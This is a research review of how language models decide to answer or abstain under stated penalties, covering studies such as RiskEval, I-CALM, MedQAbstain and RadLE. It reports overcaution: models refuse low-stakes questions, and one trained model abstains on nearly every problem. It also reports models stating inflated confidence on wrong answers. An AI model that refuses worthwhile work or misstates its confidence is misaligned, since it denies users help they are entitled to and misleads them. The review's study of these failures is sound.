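The models failed most clearly in an extreme setting, where a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Under that rule, refusing is at least as good as answering, however confident the model is, yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. In the opposite setting, where a right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost nothing, they still refused some questions.

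Wu and colleagues then tested a pure gambling version without the exam question. The model could pick one of four boxes, one of which held a prize, or decline to pick. They reworded the prompt in 100 ways to calculate a refusal rate, for example by replacing the boxes with temple doors or game-show curtains. When the models could only lose points by picking a box, they declined 93% to 99% of the time.

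### Do models fail to combine skills they already have?

Wu and colleagues interpret this gap as a failure to combine skills. On an exam question with a penalty for errors, a model has to find an answer, estimate how likely it is to be right, and weigh the payoffs by that probability. The gambling version requires only the last step, because the chance of finding the prize is plainly one in four.

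If that is the problem, doing the steps separately should help. Wu and colleagues tried this with prompt chaining, using three separate prompts. The model first answers the question with no payoffs in the prompt, then rates its confidence, and finally decides whether to submit the answer, given that confidence and the payoffs. They also wrote a "stepwise" prompt that lists the same steps but has the model do them all in one reply. The table shows the six models' average score, in points per question, when an error loses 8 points.

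| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs not mentioned | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Payoffs announced | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Stepwise prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Prompt chaining | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Chaining helped on all three question sets, while the stepwise prompt made almost no difference. On GPQA, chaining also improved the scores of two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini (from −1.74 to −0.52) and DeepSeek-R1 (from −1.41 to −0.23). Even with chaining, all eight models scored worse on GPQA at this penalty than they would have by refusing every question.

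Chaining lowered scores when the penalty for an error was small. With 8 points for a right answer and 1 lost for a wrong one, the average GPQA score fell from 0.41 of the maximum under the control prompt to 0.36 with chaining. The models refused questions on which even a blind guess would have gained points on average. Wu and colleagues suggest removing the option to refuse when the stakes are low. That would solve the problem, but someone other than the model would have to judge the stakes.

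Chaining seems to have made GPT-4o more sensitive to the payoffs. Its GPQA score rose from −3.21 to −0.05 at the penalty of 8 and stayed at 0.44 at the lowest stakes. Chaining apparently made GPT-4o mini more likely to refuse regardless of the payoffs. Its score rose from −4.27 to −0.97 at the high penalty but fell from 0.32 to 0.14 at the lowest stakes.

The models' written reasoning also supports this. GPT-4o wrote out an expected-value calculation in 98% of its chained GPQA decisions, compared with 2% under the stepwise prompt. GPT-4o mini did so in only 10% of its chained decisions, so most of its improvement must have come from something else.

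Chaining cannot correct bad confidence estimates. On GPQA, GPT-4o with chained prompts lost 1.12 points per question when the penalty for an error was 4 points, but only 0.05 when the penalty was 8. This is probably because many of its confidence figures were between 0.8 and 0.889, high enough to answer under the milder rule but not under the harsher one. The model was right on only about half of the questions, so those figures were far too high. Wu and colleagues found that confidence was more accurate when the second prompt contained only the letter of the answer, without the model's reasoning. This version also gave the higher final score in 10 of 12 comparisons.

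A failure to combine skills does not explain the results in the most extreme setting well. A right answer there earns nothing, so refusing is never worse than answering, and the model needs no confidence estimate and hardly any arithmetic to choose. The models still answered most of the questions. Perhaps training has given them a strong habit of answering real questions, and a choice among boxes does not trigger that habit.

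An experiment by Moon on 12 versions of small open models supports this alternative. Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, announced a threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The model only had to compare two numbers. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. When Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.182. Scores for versions of Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, rose from at most 0.05 to between 0.30 and 0.51. Something else may explain part of this difference, because Tulu 3 and one other model gave their own estimate about as much weight as the probability in the prompt.

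### RiskEval: penalties of up to 100

Wang and colleagues used RiskEval to test ten newer models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100. Nothing else in the prompt changed between runs, and the prompt did not include the threshold that the penalty implied. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems). There were 128 questions per penalty from Humanity's Last Exam and from GSM8K.

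Abstention and stated confidence barely changed across the range of penalties. A second version of the prompt, which told the models to abstain if their confidence was too low, made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence reached it and otherwise counting the question as an abstention. The table shows the effect for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are points per question divided by $1+\lambda$, so −0.5 at a penalty of 10 is a loss of 5.5 points per question. The last column, calculated from the two scores, is the share of the model's loss that this rule removed.

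| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with confidence | Score from own decisions | Score with outside rule | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 0.761 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 | 67% |
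| Qwen3-Next-Think | 0.935 | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 | 40% |

The outside rule raised the scores of all ten models by 0.31 to 0.69, but none reached 0, the score for abstaining on every question. GPT-5-nano came closest, at −0.004, because its confidence was so low that the rule must have withheld nearly all of its answers. Its score therefore isn't evidence that its confidence was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

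### How much of the RiskEval result is a fault?

When only the penalty for an error changes, a model's stated confidence should stay the same, and only an unchanged abstention rate can be a fault. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are not "cost-aware" when they state their confidence and do not respond strategically when they decide whether to answer. The first criticism is mistaken, and Wang and colleagues themselves call stable confidence desirable in an appendix to the study.

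Even then, the models' decisions to answer or abstain sometimes matched their stated confidence. All ten were badly overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, with expected calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85. Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions matched its stated confidence on 62% of the questions, presumably because that confidence was often above 90%. Following its confidence exactly would have removed 40% of its loss. The other 60% came from errors in the confidence, which no decision rule based on it could have removed. GPT-5-nano, by contrast, answered despite low confidence.

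GPQA Diamond gives cleaner evidence that models ignore the penalty, because several models were fairly well calibrated on it. At penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5-mini's calibration error was only 0.089, but its decisions agreed with its confidence on just 16% of questions. It scored −0.181 with its own decisions and 0.007 with the outside rule. The second score is small partly because even answering every question correctly would score only 0.09 at a penalty of 10 and 0.01 at a penalty of 100.

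On GSM8K, keeping the abstention rate the same as the penalty rose was often the right policy. Llama 4 Maverick's confidence averaged 0.999 on these easy problems, and 99.4% of its decisions at the high penalties were consistent with that confidence. GPT-5-nano was underconfident on GSM8K, so applying an outside threshold to its confidence withheld correct answers and slightly lowered its score, from 0.005 to 0.002.

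### The wording of the option to abstain

The flat curves in RiskEval seem to conflict with the results of Kalai and colleagues, whose four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Kalai and colleagues tested full-size leading models, while RiskEval mostly used smaller or cheaper ones. The prompts also differed. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold, so their models did not have to calculate that a penalty of 9 requires 90% confidence. Giving both prompts to the same large models would show which difference matters.

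Converting a penalty into a threshold does not appear to be the main obstacle for small models. Moon gave short factual questions to 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models abstained on 20% of the questions when the prompt stated a threshold of 0.75 and on 24% when it stated the equivalent point penalty. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'," abstention rose to 91%. The same line raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt contained no scoring rule.

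Changing the threshold itself had little effect. With the extra line in the prompt, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, which multiplies the implied penalty by nine, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, although the rule requires it to rise. The small models had little room to abstain more once they were abstaining on 93% of questions, but this explains only part of the result, because four other models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line included, and the higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 points. One of them, Qwen3-14B, had responded fairly well to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability, but not when it made decisions about its own answers.

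A high abstention rate under a stated penalty may therefore be a response to the mention of abstaining rather than to the penalty. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) separates the two effects by varying both the instruction to abstain and the penalty. It removes the correct option from multiple-choice questions but still offers 4 points for a correct answer and deducts 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one. In Moon's summary, the instruction had more effect than the size of the penalty. However, this is a weak test of sensitivity to penalties, because the confidence needed to justify answering ranges only from 0.11 to 0.33, and a model that notices that every option is wrong should abstain at all three penalties.

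### Rewarding abstention

In the experiments of Wu and colleagues and in RiskEval, abstaining earned 0 points. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewarded it instead. Its prompt gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", which puts the threshold for answering at 0.7. The prompt also asks the model to state its confidence as a number and lists five principles, including being truthful, being humble and making no assumptions without evidence.

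They tested the prompt in two stages. The model first answers or abstains. If it abstains, a second prompt requires its best guess, which shows whether the model withheld a right or a wrong answer. Zong and colleagues summarise the result as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. It is 1 if the model withholds every wrong answer and no right ones, and 0 if abstention is unrelated to correctness.

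On PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions under a plain prompt and got 53% of those answers wrong. With I-CALM it answered 56% and got 36% of them wrong. It withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones, a difference of 0.44.

I-CALM looks less impressive when compared with a simple outside threshold. Zong and colleagues also ranked the answers by the model's stated confidence and kept the top ones, at the same coverage as I-CALM, instead of letting the model decide when to abstain. They report that I-CALM's selection measure was 28.7% better on average than the best such baseline. It was 8% worse for GPT-5 mini, 16% better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 78% better for Llama 3 8B, so most of the average advantage comes from the oldest and weakest of the three models.

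Removing any part of the prompt changed how GPT-5 mini performed. Without the announced payoffs, coverage rose from 56% to 76% and the error rate among its answers from 36% to 43%. Without the principles, coverage was 68% and the error rate 42%. Without the request for confidence, the model answered only 25% of the questions and was worse at choosing which ones to leave unanswered. One of the principles is to take responsibility for the consequences of one's words, but none specifies the penalty for an error. A prompt can therefore increase abstention without changing the announced payoffs.

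Zong and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini with extreme payoffs, a more direct test of whether payoffs affect its responses. The thresholds below are derived from the payoffs, and the coverage figures are approximate.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.014 | 75% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 69% | 41.8% |
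| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.994 | 69% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 43% | 28.5% |

(The published coverage for the +1, −1, +0.4 row is 0.564, which looks like a misprint, since the row's other figures imply 0.69. The coverage figures for the +100 and +40 rows come from the same calculation.)

Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 points barely changed how often GPT-5 mini abstained, even though at 100 it should have answered only when it was 99.4% sure. Raising the reward for abstaining had a much larger effect. But the model still answered about 43% of the questions when abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, and it abstained on a quarter of them when a right answer earned 100. Some of the incentives moved its behavior in the expected direction, but it did not consistently choose the option with the higher expected score.

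### Training models to abstain

Training might produce a threshold if prompts do not. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training for this decision, both starting from the open model Qwen3-14B. The first trained the model itself to answer or say "IDK", using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards responses that score well. The second left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to judge whether each of its answers was correct. The selector was trained on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and its scores were calibrated on 500 further questions. An answer was given only if its calibrated score exceeded the threshold.

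A right answer earned $1-\tau$ points, a wrong one lost $\tau$ and an abstention earned 0. This is the usual penalty rule multiplied by $1-\tau$, so the best decisions are the same. Reinforcement learning used values of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 for the threshold $\tau$. The main test used 0.65 and 0.85, equivalent to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7 under the usual rule, to check whether the model had learned a general rule or only how to respond at the three training thresholds.

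The original model, given only the threshold in its prompt, answered 79% of 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, got 43% of those answers wrong and scored −0.141. A filter that used the original model's own calibrated judgement of each answer let through 20%, of which 23% were wrong, and scored 0.024. The trained selector let through more answers (31%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5%). It scored 0.042, which was 0.018 higher than the filter (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026).

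Reinforcement learning gave no clear result. Terven and colleagues ran four versions three times each, and the best version averaged 0.009. The intervals for all three planned comparisons between versions included zero. The training also did not make the model noticeably more sensitive to the stakes. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by 2.0 percentage points in a version whose training penalty varied with the threshold, and by 2.2 points in a control version with a fixed penalty. With the selector, which applies the threshold from outside the model, coverage fell from about 41% to 21%.

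The way the training scores responses may explain part of this. For each question, the method samples eight responses and reinforces those that score above the average of the others. If all eight are answers, a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. The penalty therefore affects what the model learns only when some of the responses are abstentions.

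The selector's success also depended on the type of question. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, it scored −0.012, which was better than the original filter's −0.031 but worse than abstaining on everything. Automatic grading was too strict on both sets. A single annotator, working from labels that ChatGPT had proposed, checked 150 responses and accepted 40 that the grader had marked wrong. Correcting these grades barely changed the TriviaQA result.

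Training with a heavy penalty can also produce a model that abstains on nearly every problem. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to solve GSM8K problems or say "I don't know". It was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so at a penalty of 2.34, answering every problem would score the same as abstaining on every problem. When the training penalty was lower than that, the model kept answering. When it was four times as high, the model abstained on at least 99% of the problems, including every one that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. The model had learned to treat all problems the same way, whereas the threshold rule would have had it answer the ones it could reliably solve.

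Moon trained a model with 7 billion parameters on examples of correct decisions at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%. After training on four thresholds, the model correctly answered less often as the threshold rose, taking 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But at 0.75 it still did no better than a model that always abstains, and adding the same sentence to the prompt still removed its caution. Other training may work better, since these results come from one training recipe and Moon cites earlier work in which models trained for a single high penalty did better than a threshold applied outside the model.

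Statistical methods can choose an outside threshold with a guarantee, for instance that with 95% probability at most 20% of the accepted answers will be wrong, provided that future questions resemble the calibration questions. With 200 calibration questions per task, *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) could certify a 20% error limit for only 3 of 22 model-task combinations, and a 10% limit for none. The rule for choosing the threshold matters too. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which an earlier rule misses its error target even though future questions resemble the calibration questions.

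### Which generation of models do these findings cover?

Wu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and two reasoning models from early 2025. RiskEval and the study by Kalai and colleagues cover models released up to the end of 2025, and I-CALM adds Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from March 2026. No one seems to have published experiments with announced penalties on the newest flagship models, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, although their developers' system cards may contain some. The flat abstention curves may not apply to those models.

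*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on more recent models. It tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Half of its 15,000 questions have an answer and half call for a refusal, for example because information is missing. To estimate how serious an error on each question would be, language models repeatedly compared four questions and picked the ones where an error would be most and least serious. Their ranking correlated with that of 25 human annotators at 0.71. A wrong answer loses points in proportion to its estimated seriousness, and refusing an answerable question loses 2 points.

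The prompts did not state these penalties, so the benchmark tests whether a model can recognise the stakes without being told. Lei and colleagues compared a plain prompt with a simple hint about refusing and with an instruction to assess the risk of each question before answering. On their overall measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the hint raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 0.630 to 0.699, and the risk instruction raised it only to 0.642. Qwen3.7 Plus rose from 0.663 to 0.768 with the hint, but only to 0.666 with the risk instruction. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the risk instruction worked slightly better than the hint. As in Moon's experiments, reminding a model that it may refuse usually worked better than drawing its attention to the consequences.

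More capable models did not reliably do better either. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5, but it refused only 62% of the questions that called for refusal, compared with 80% for GPT-5. Its overall score was slightly lower, at 0.730 against 0.735. Lei and colleagues turned reasoning on in four models, which increased the share of right answers but reduced the share of appropriate refusals.

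A high refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is being cautious about risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (November 2026) gave models a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, with no factual question to answer. It excluded Claude Opus 5.5 because a safety filter blocked so many of the requests. In one task about autonomy, the refusal rate was 89% when the prompt presented the gamble first and 1% when it presented the sure option first. Neither the expected value nor the spread of the outcomes explained the pattern, so it would have been a mistake to count these refusals as caution.

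## Do models hold back on medical questions?

People who ask a chatbot about a drug or a lump do not state a penalty for a wrong answer, so the model has to recognise from the subject that an error could injure someone. In most studies of this, researchers try to make medical exam questions unanswerable, and models usually pick an answer anyway. These results suggest that models abstain too little, but they do not show whether the medical subject makes any difference, because the studies do not compare the same question under different stakes. A small study from 2025 comes close to that comparison, and the models it tested declined to answer more often when the illness was severe.

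*When silence is safer*, a review of research on abstention in healthcare, reports that models often answer when they are very uncertain, when they lack some of the relevant information, and when they would do better to refuse. The first two situations concern uncertainty, which more information about the patient might remove. The third can concern safety, because a request can be dangerous even if the model could answer it accurately. To test abstention from uncertainty, researchers need to know whether the withheld answer would have been wrong, but for safety they need clinicians to judge the harm an answer could do, as with the suicide questions that Cantor and colleagues used. Most medical benchmarks test only abstention from uncertainty.

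### Exam questions without the right answer

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, built the MedQAbstain benchmark from existing multiple-choice exams. They deleted the correct option, added "I abstain", and presented the choice to abstain as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. They also asked the models for their confidence. The models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question.

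*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exams, replacing the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table compares each model's results before and after the replacement. The last column is the share of all 500 questions that the model answered wrongly with a stated confidence above 0.8.

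| Model | Accuracy, original | Confidence, original | Abstention, answer removed | Confidence, answer removed | Confident errors, answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 0.91 | 38% | 0.86 | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 0.90 | 37% | 0.87 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 0.81 | 19% | 0.69 | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 0.91 | 16% | 0.97 | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 0.99 | 24% | 1.00 | 76% |

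A model that picked at random among three wrong options and the abstain option would abstain on 25% of the questions. GPT-5, Llama and Mistral all abstained less than that. Average confidence fell somewhat in the three OpenAI models and rose in the other two, although no listed answer was correct any longer. (The averages appear to include the model's confidence when it chose to abstain, so they don't purely describe wrong answers.)

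GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but made far fewer confident errors. Only 23% of its wrong answers had a stated confidence above 0.8, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. Someone who ignored every GPT-5 answer at or below 0.8 would have avoided about three quarters of its errors. They would probably also have discarded many right answers, since GPT-5's confidence on the original questions averaged only 0.81. Still, measuring only abstention would miss the doubt in GPT-5's stated confidence. GPT-5 was the most cautious of the five models by confidence, though it looks like one of the less cautious by abstention alone.

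For the two small open models, Tahermazandarani and colleagues also found a wide gap between stated confidence and token-probability confidence. Llama's stated confidence averaged 0.97, while its token-probability confidence averaged 0.28. An even split among four options would give 0.25, so the token probabilities suggest a near-random choice. Kim and Kang showed that token probabilities depend heavily on the text before the answer, so part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured them.

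*CLEAR*, which also removes the correct option, tested 17 models and included complex real cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. On those cases, GPT-5.2 abstained much less often when the abstain option was "I don't know" than when it was "None of the Above". Its abstention rate fell further, to 20%, when the option was "I need assistance". The pattern was similar across all the models. When "I need assistance" was listed beside only one wrong diagnosis, the models chose it 36% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Asking for help so rarely could be dangerous in a clinic, where the best way to abstain is often to hand the case to someone else.

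*CLEAR* also reports that larger models have a wider "humility deficit", the difference between how often a model finds the right answer when it is listed and how often the model abstains when that answer is missing. But the deficit can grow without any loss of caution. If accuracy rises from 60% to 90% while abstention stays at 40%, the deficit grows from 20 to 50 percentage points. As the researchers added plausible wrong options, GPT-5.2's abstention rate fell three to four times as fast as its accuracy. This is more worrying, because more competing diagnoses should make a doctor more hesitant to commit to one.

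Deleting the right option does not always make a question unanswerable, though. If nitrofurantoin is removed from the warfarin question, one of the other three drugs is still the *least likely* of the three to strengthen warfarin's effect, and a model that picks it has answered the question as written. This problem could affect many questions, because medical exams often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. The wording used by Tahermazandarani and colleagues creates a second problem. A model that can identify nitrofurantoin as the answer has sufficient information, so the option stating that information is insufficient is false, and the model has to choose among four options that all look wrong.

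Some of the low abstention rates may therefore come from the design of the tests. The hidden questions in MedQAbstain avoid both problems. Without the question, a model has no basis for choosing one diagnosis over another, and "I abstain" makes no false statement about the evidence. The models still rarely abstained, which is the best evidence from this group of studies that they pick an answer by default.

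### Warnings and missing details

Tahermazandarani and colleagues did not remove any details from the cases in either of their experiments, although they describe their study as a test of missing clinical information. In one experiment they replaced the correct option, and in the other they kept all the original options and added a warning to the prompt. The mildest warning was that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest was that the information might not be enough for a definite diagnosis, with an instruction to answer cautiously if unsure.

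The warnings barely changed accuracy. GPT-5 got 82.8% right without a warning and 83.6% with the strongest one, and no model's accuracy fell by more than 2.4 percentage points. Average confidence fell in all five models, by 0.01 to 0.04. A calibrated model should have kept its confidence almost unchanged, because the cases were as complete as before and the models were about as likely to be right. Tahermazandarani and colleagues instead treat the small drop as a failure to register uncertainty. Four of the models were at fault because they were already overconfident without a warning. A warning that lowers confidence can improve such a model's calibration by accident, and this seems to have happened to GPT-4o mini. Its confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.86, and its confident errors fell from 24.8% to 16.2% of the questions, although it made slightly more errors overall.

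Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, had GPT-4.1 mini find and delete the details that a reader would need to answer each exam question. They then tested models on the original and shortened versions of each question, both with and without an abstain option.

Machcha and colleagues measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of plausible answers instead of one. They first took questions with known answers and noted the probability the model gave to each correct option. They then chose a cutoff that 90% of those probabilities met or exceeded. For a new question, the set contains every option whose probability is at least the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.15, a model that gives four options probabilities of 0.92, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01 has a set of one, while probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 give a set of two. If new questions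 resemble the earlier ones, about 90% of the sets will contain the right answer. A model that is less able to tell the options apart needs larger sets to reach 90%, so the average set size can serve as a measure of uncertainty.

Adding an abstain option enlarged the sets more than deleting essential details did, and doing both enlarged them most. This pattern held for most models but not consistently for GPT-4.1. Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering the option makes models more aware of their uncertainty. However, the option also takes probability away from the other answers and can enter the set itself, so a larger set does not necessarily mean that the model has more doubt about the diagnosis.

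More troublingly, the missing details made little difference, even though human annotators rated most of them as essential. The annotators judged abstention to be the right response to 77.55% of the shortened questions they labelled. The model abstained on only 13.16% of these, and 71.43% of its abstentions matched their judgement.

Machcha and colleagues take the last figure to mean that the model rarely abstains without need. But the annotators wanted abstention in 77.55% of cases, so abstaining at random would have matched their judgment slightly more often. The three percentages also exactly match a sample of 49 questions in which the annotators wanted abstention on 38 and the model abstained on 7, including 5 of those 38. If that was the sample, seven abstentions are too few to judge how well the model chose them. The 33 missed cases are more informative and suggest that the model abstains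 too rarely, as do the other exam studies.

In the Qwen models that Machcha and colleagues tested with and without extended reasoning, turning it on slightly raised accuracy and slightly lowered abstention.

### Asking for more information

A doctor with an incomplete history would normally ask another question before giving up on a diagnosis. Asking can be much more valuable when an error would do serious harm, as the earlier arithmetic on checking showed. Exams with a single abstain option cannot measure this behavior, because a model that needs one more fact and a model that needs a doctor to take over must pick the same option.

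Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, separated the two. They tested three newer models on 50 synthetic patient cases, each shown with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of its evidence, making 200 combinations. The model could give a diagnosis, ask for more information or hand the case to a clinician. The prompt did not state how much evidence was missing, so the model had to judge that from the case itself. If it asked, it could choose one item of the withheld evidence, and then had to diagnose or hand over the case.

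The models did respond to the amount of evidence. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more evidence in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of it and in 50% when it had all of it. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three quarters of the evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra also diagnosed more often with more evidence, but handed over more cases than Gemini. These results are more encouraging than those from the exams, perhaps because the models are newer, or because asking for a missing fact is more natural than choosing "I abstain" from a list.

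The three models nevertheless differed widely in when they treated the evidence as sufficient. They did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 combinations, including 37 of the 50 where they had all the evidence. Qwen's requests for more evidence at that stage could not be met because the case file had nothing left. These requests were not necessarily all mistakes, since Qwen lacked that information and a real doctor could have ordered another test. But they cannot all have been good judgement if Gemini's 92% rate was too, and Yang and Wu's comparison does not establish the right rate.

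More information made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis without clearly making it more accurate. In the 105 cases where Yang and Wu could supply the item Qwen requested, they compared it with an item drawn at random from the same file. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time with the requested item and 57% with the random one. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and the rate of correct diagnoses did not reliably improve. Compared with a version that could only diagnose or abstain, the version that could also request information avoided some wrong diagnoses but lost some correct ones.

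### Radiologists and models on the same scale

RadLE (Radiology's Last Exam) compares models with doctors on difficult scans. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released the first version, with 50 cases, in September 2025. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that expert radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best earlier model, GPT-5, 30%. Gemini 3.0 Pro got 51% in its web version and averaged 57% over three runs with more reasoning.

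The second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and also tests whether a model defers to a human when it should. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the lab tested 16 models and a panel of radiologists. The models rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A right answer given with high confidence earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and "I don't know" scores 0, so the maximum score is 2,000.

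The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The strongest models were nearly as accurate as the radiologists, so much of the remaining gap must come from their confidence in wrong answers. For example, a model that is right on 120 scans and wrong on 80, always with full confidence, scores 400. If it had answered "I don't know" on 40 of the scans it got wrong, it would have scored 800 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

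Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on a separate index of how well models refer uncertain cases to specialists. Open-weight models and models trained specifically for medicine did worse. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with considerable confidence.

RadLE 2.0 penalizes a confident error more than an ordinary exam does, but not severely. At full confidence, an error loses as much as a right answer gains, so the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Under this rule, a model that is 60% sure of a tumour should report full confidence, because it gains 2 points on average, though few patients would want their scans read that way. If the points at lower confidence levels are smaller but equally symmetrical, the rule also rewards exaggeration. The same model would average only 1 point by reporting half the confidence, even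 though that would be closer to the truth. A harsher deduction for confident errors than for hesitant ones, as in the Brier score or the Behavioral Alignment Score, would remove that incentive.

### What a medical subject confuses with high stakes

None of these tests shows whether models are more careful *because* the subject is medical. Comparing abstention on medical questions with abstention on questions about films, for example, would not isolate the effect of higher stakes, because the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

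Abstention rates alone don't show whether a model is more cautious on medical questions, because they also depend on how often its confidence reaches the threshold for answering. Suppose a model answers any question on which its confidence is at least 0.8. If it reaches 0.8 on 90% of film questions and 70% of medical ones, it will abstain three times as often on medicine, even though its threshold doesn't depend on risk. Another model might use a threshold of 0.95 for medicine and 0.8 for film, yet abstain equally often on both because it is better at medicine. Human abstention depends on difficulty too. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians grading answers could abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge, and they did so more often on harder questions. The link between abstention and difficulty varied among the models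 that graded the same answers.

A researcher could compare only medical and film questions on which the model is equally confident. This would remove much of the difference in difficulty, but not other differences. Old exam questions may have been in the training data, so a model may be sure of an answer it has memorised but less sure about a real patient with the same disease. Safety training may also have taught the model to send people to a doctor whenever certain words appear, in which case it would decline to discuss a harmless blister as readily as a dangerous dose.

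Asking the same question with different stakes, as in the two versions of the warfarin example, largely avoids these problems. The experiments with announced penalties vary the stakes with points. The nearest equivalent with medical consequences is *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025).

The researchers wrote questions in the voice of patients asking what probability a word such as "rare", "possible" or "common" means. They used ten such words and varied how severe the medical condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious. Four chatbots each answered 800 questions in March 2025, and the researchers counted a reply as an abstention if it contained no number. The table's figures for mild conditions and calm wording are calculated from the published overall rates, assuming that half of the questions were about mild conditions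 and half used calm wording.

| Model | Mild condition | Severe condition | Calm wording | Anxious wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 89% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 91% | 95% | 92% | 94% |
| Grok 2.0 | 66% | 87% | 61% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 39% | 19% | 43% |

All four models abstained more when the condition was severe. Overall, severity multiplied the odds of abstaining by 3.25 (95% interval 2.46 to 4.30). The word to be explained stayed the same, so this result cannot come from a change of subject or a harder vocabulary question, as the difference between medicine and films could. It suggests that models can respond to stakes that are not expressed in points.

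However, the models may not have been responding to the harm an error could cause. Anxious wording multiplied the odds of withholding a number by 4.63, more than severity did, although a patient's tone is a poor guide to how much damage a wrong number would do. The models may instead have learned to offer reassurance rather than figures when a question shows signs of distress or names a serious disease. It is also unclear whether withholding numbers was safer. Jackson and colleagues point out that patients generally prefer to get numbers, and that worried people are more likely to look for health information online.

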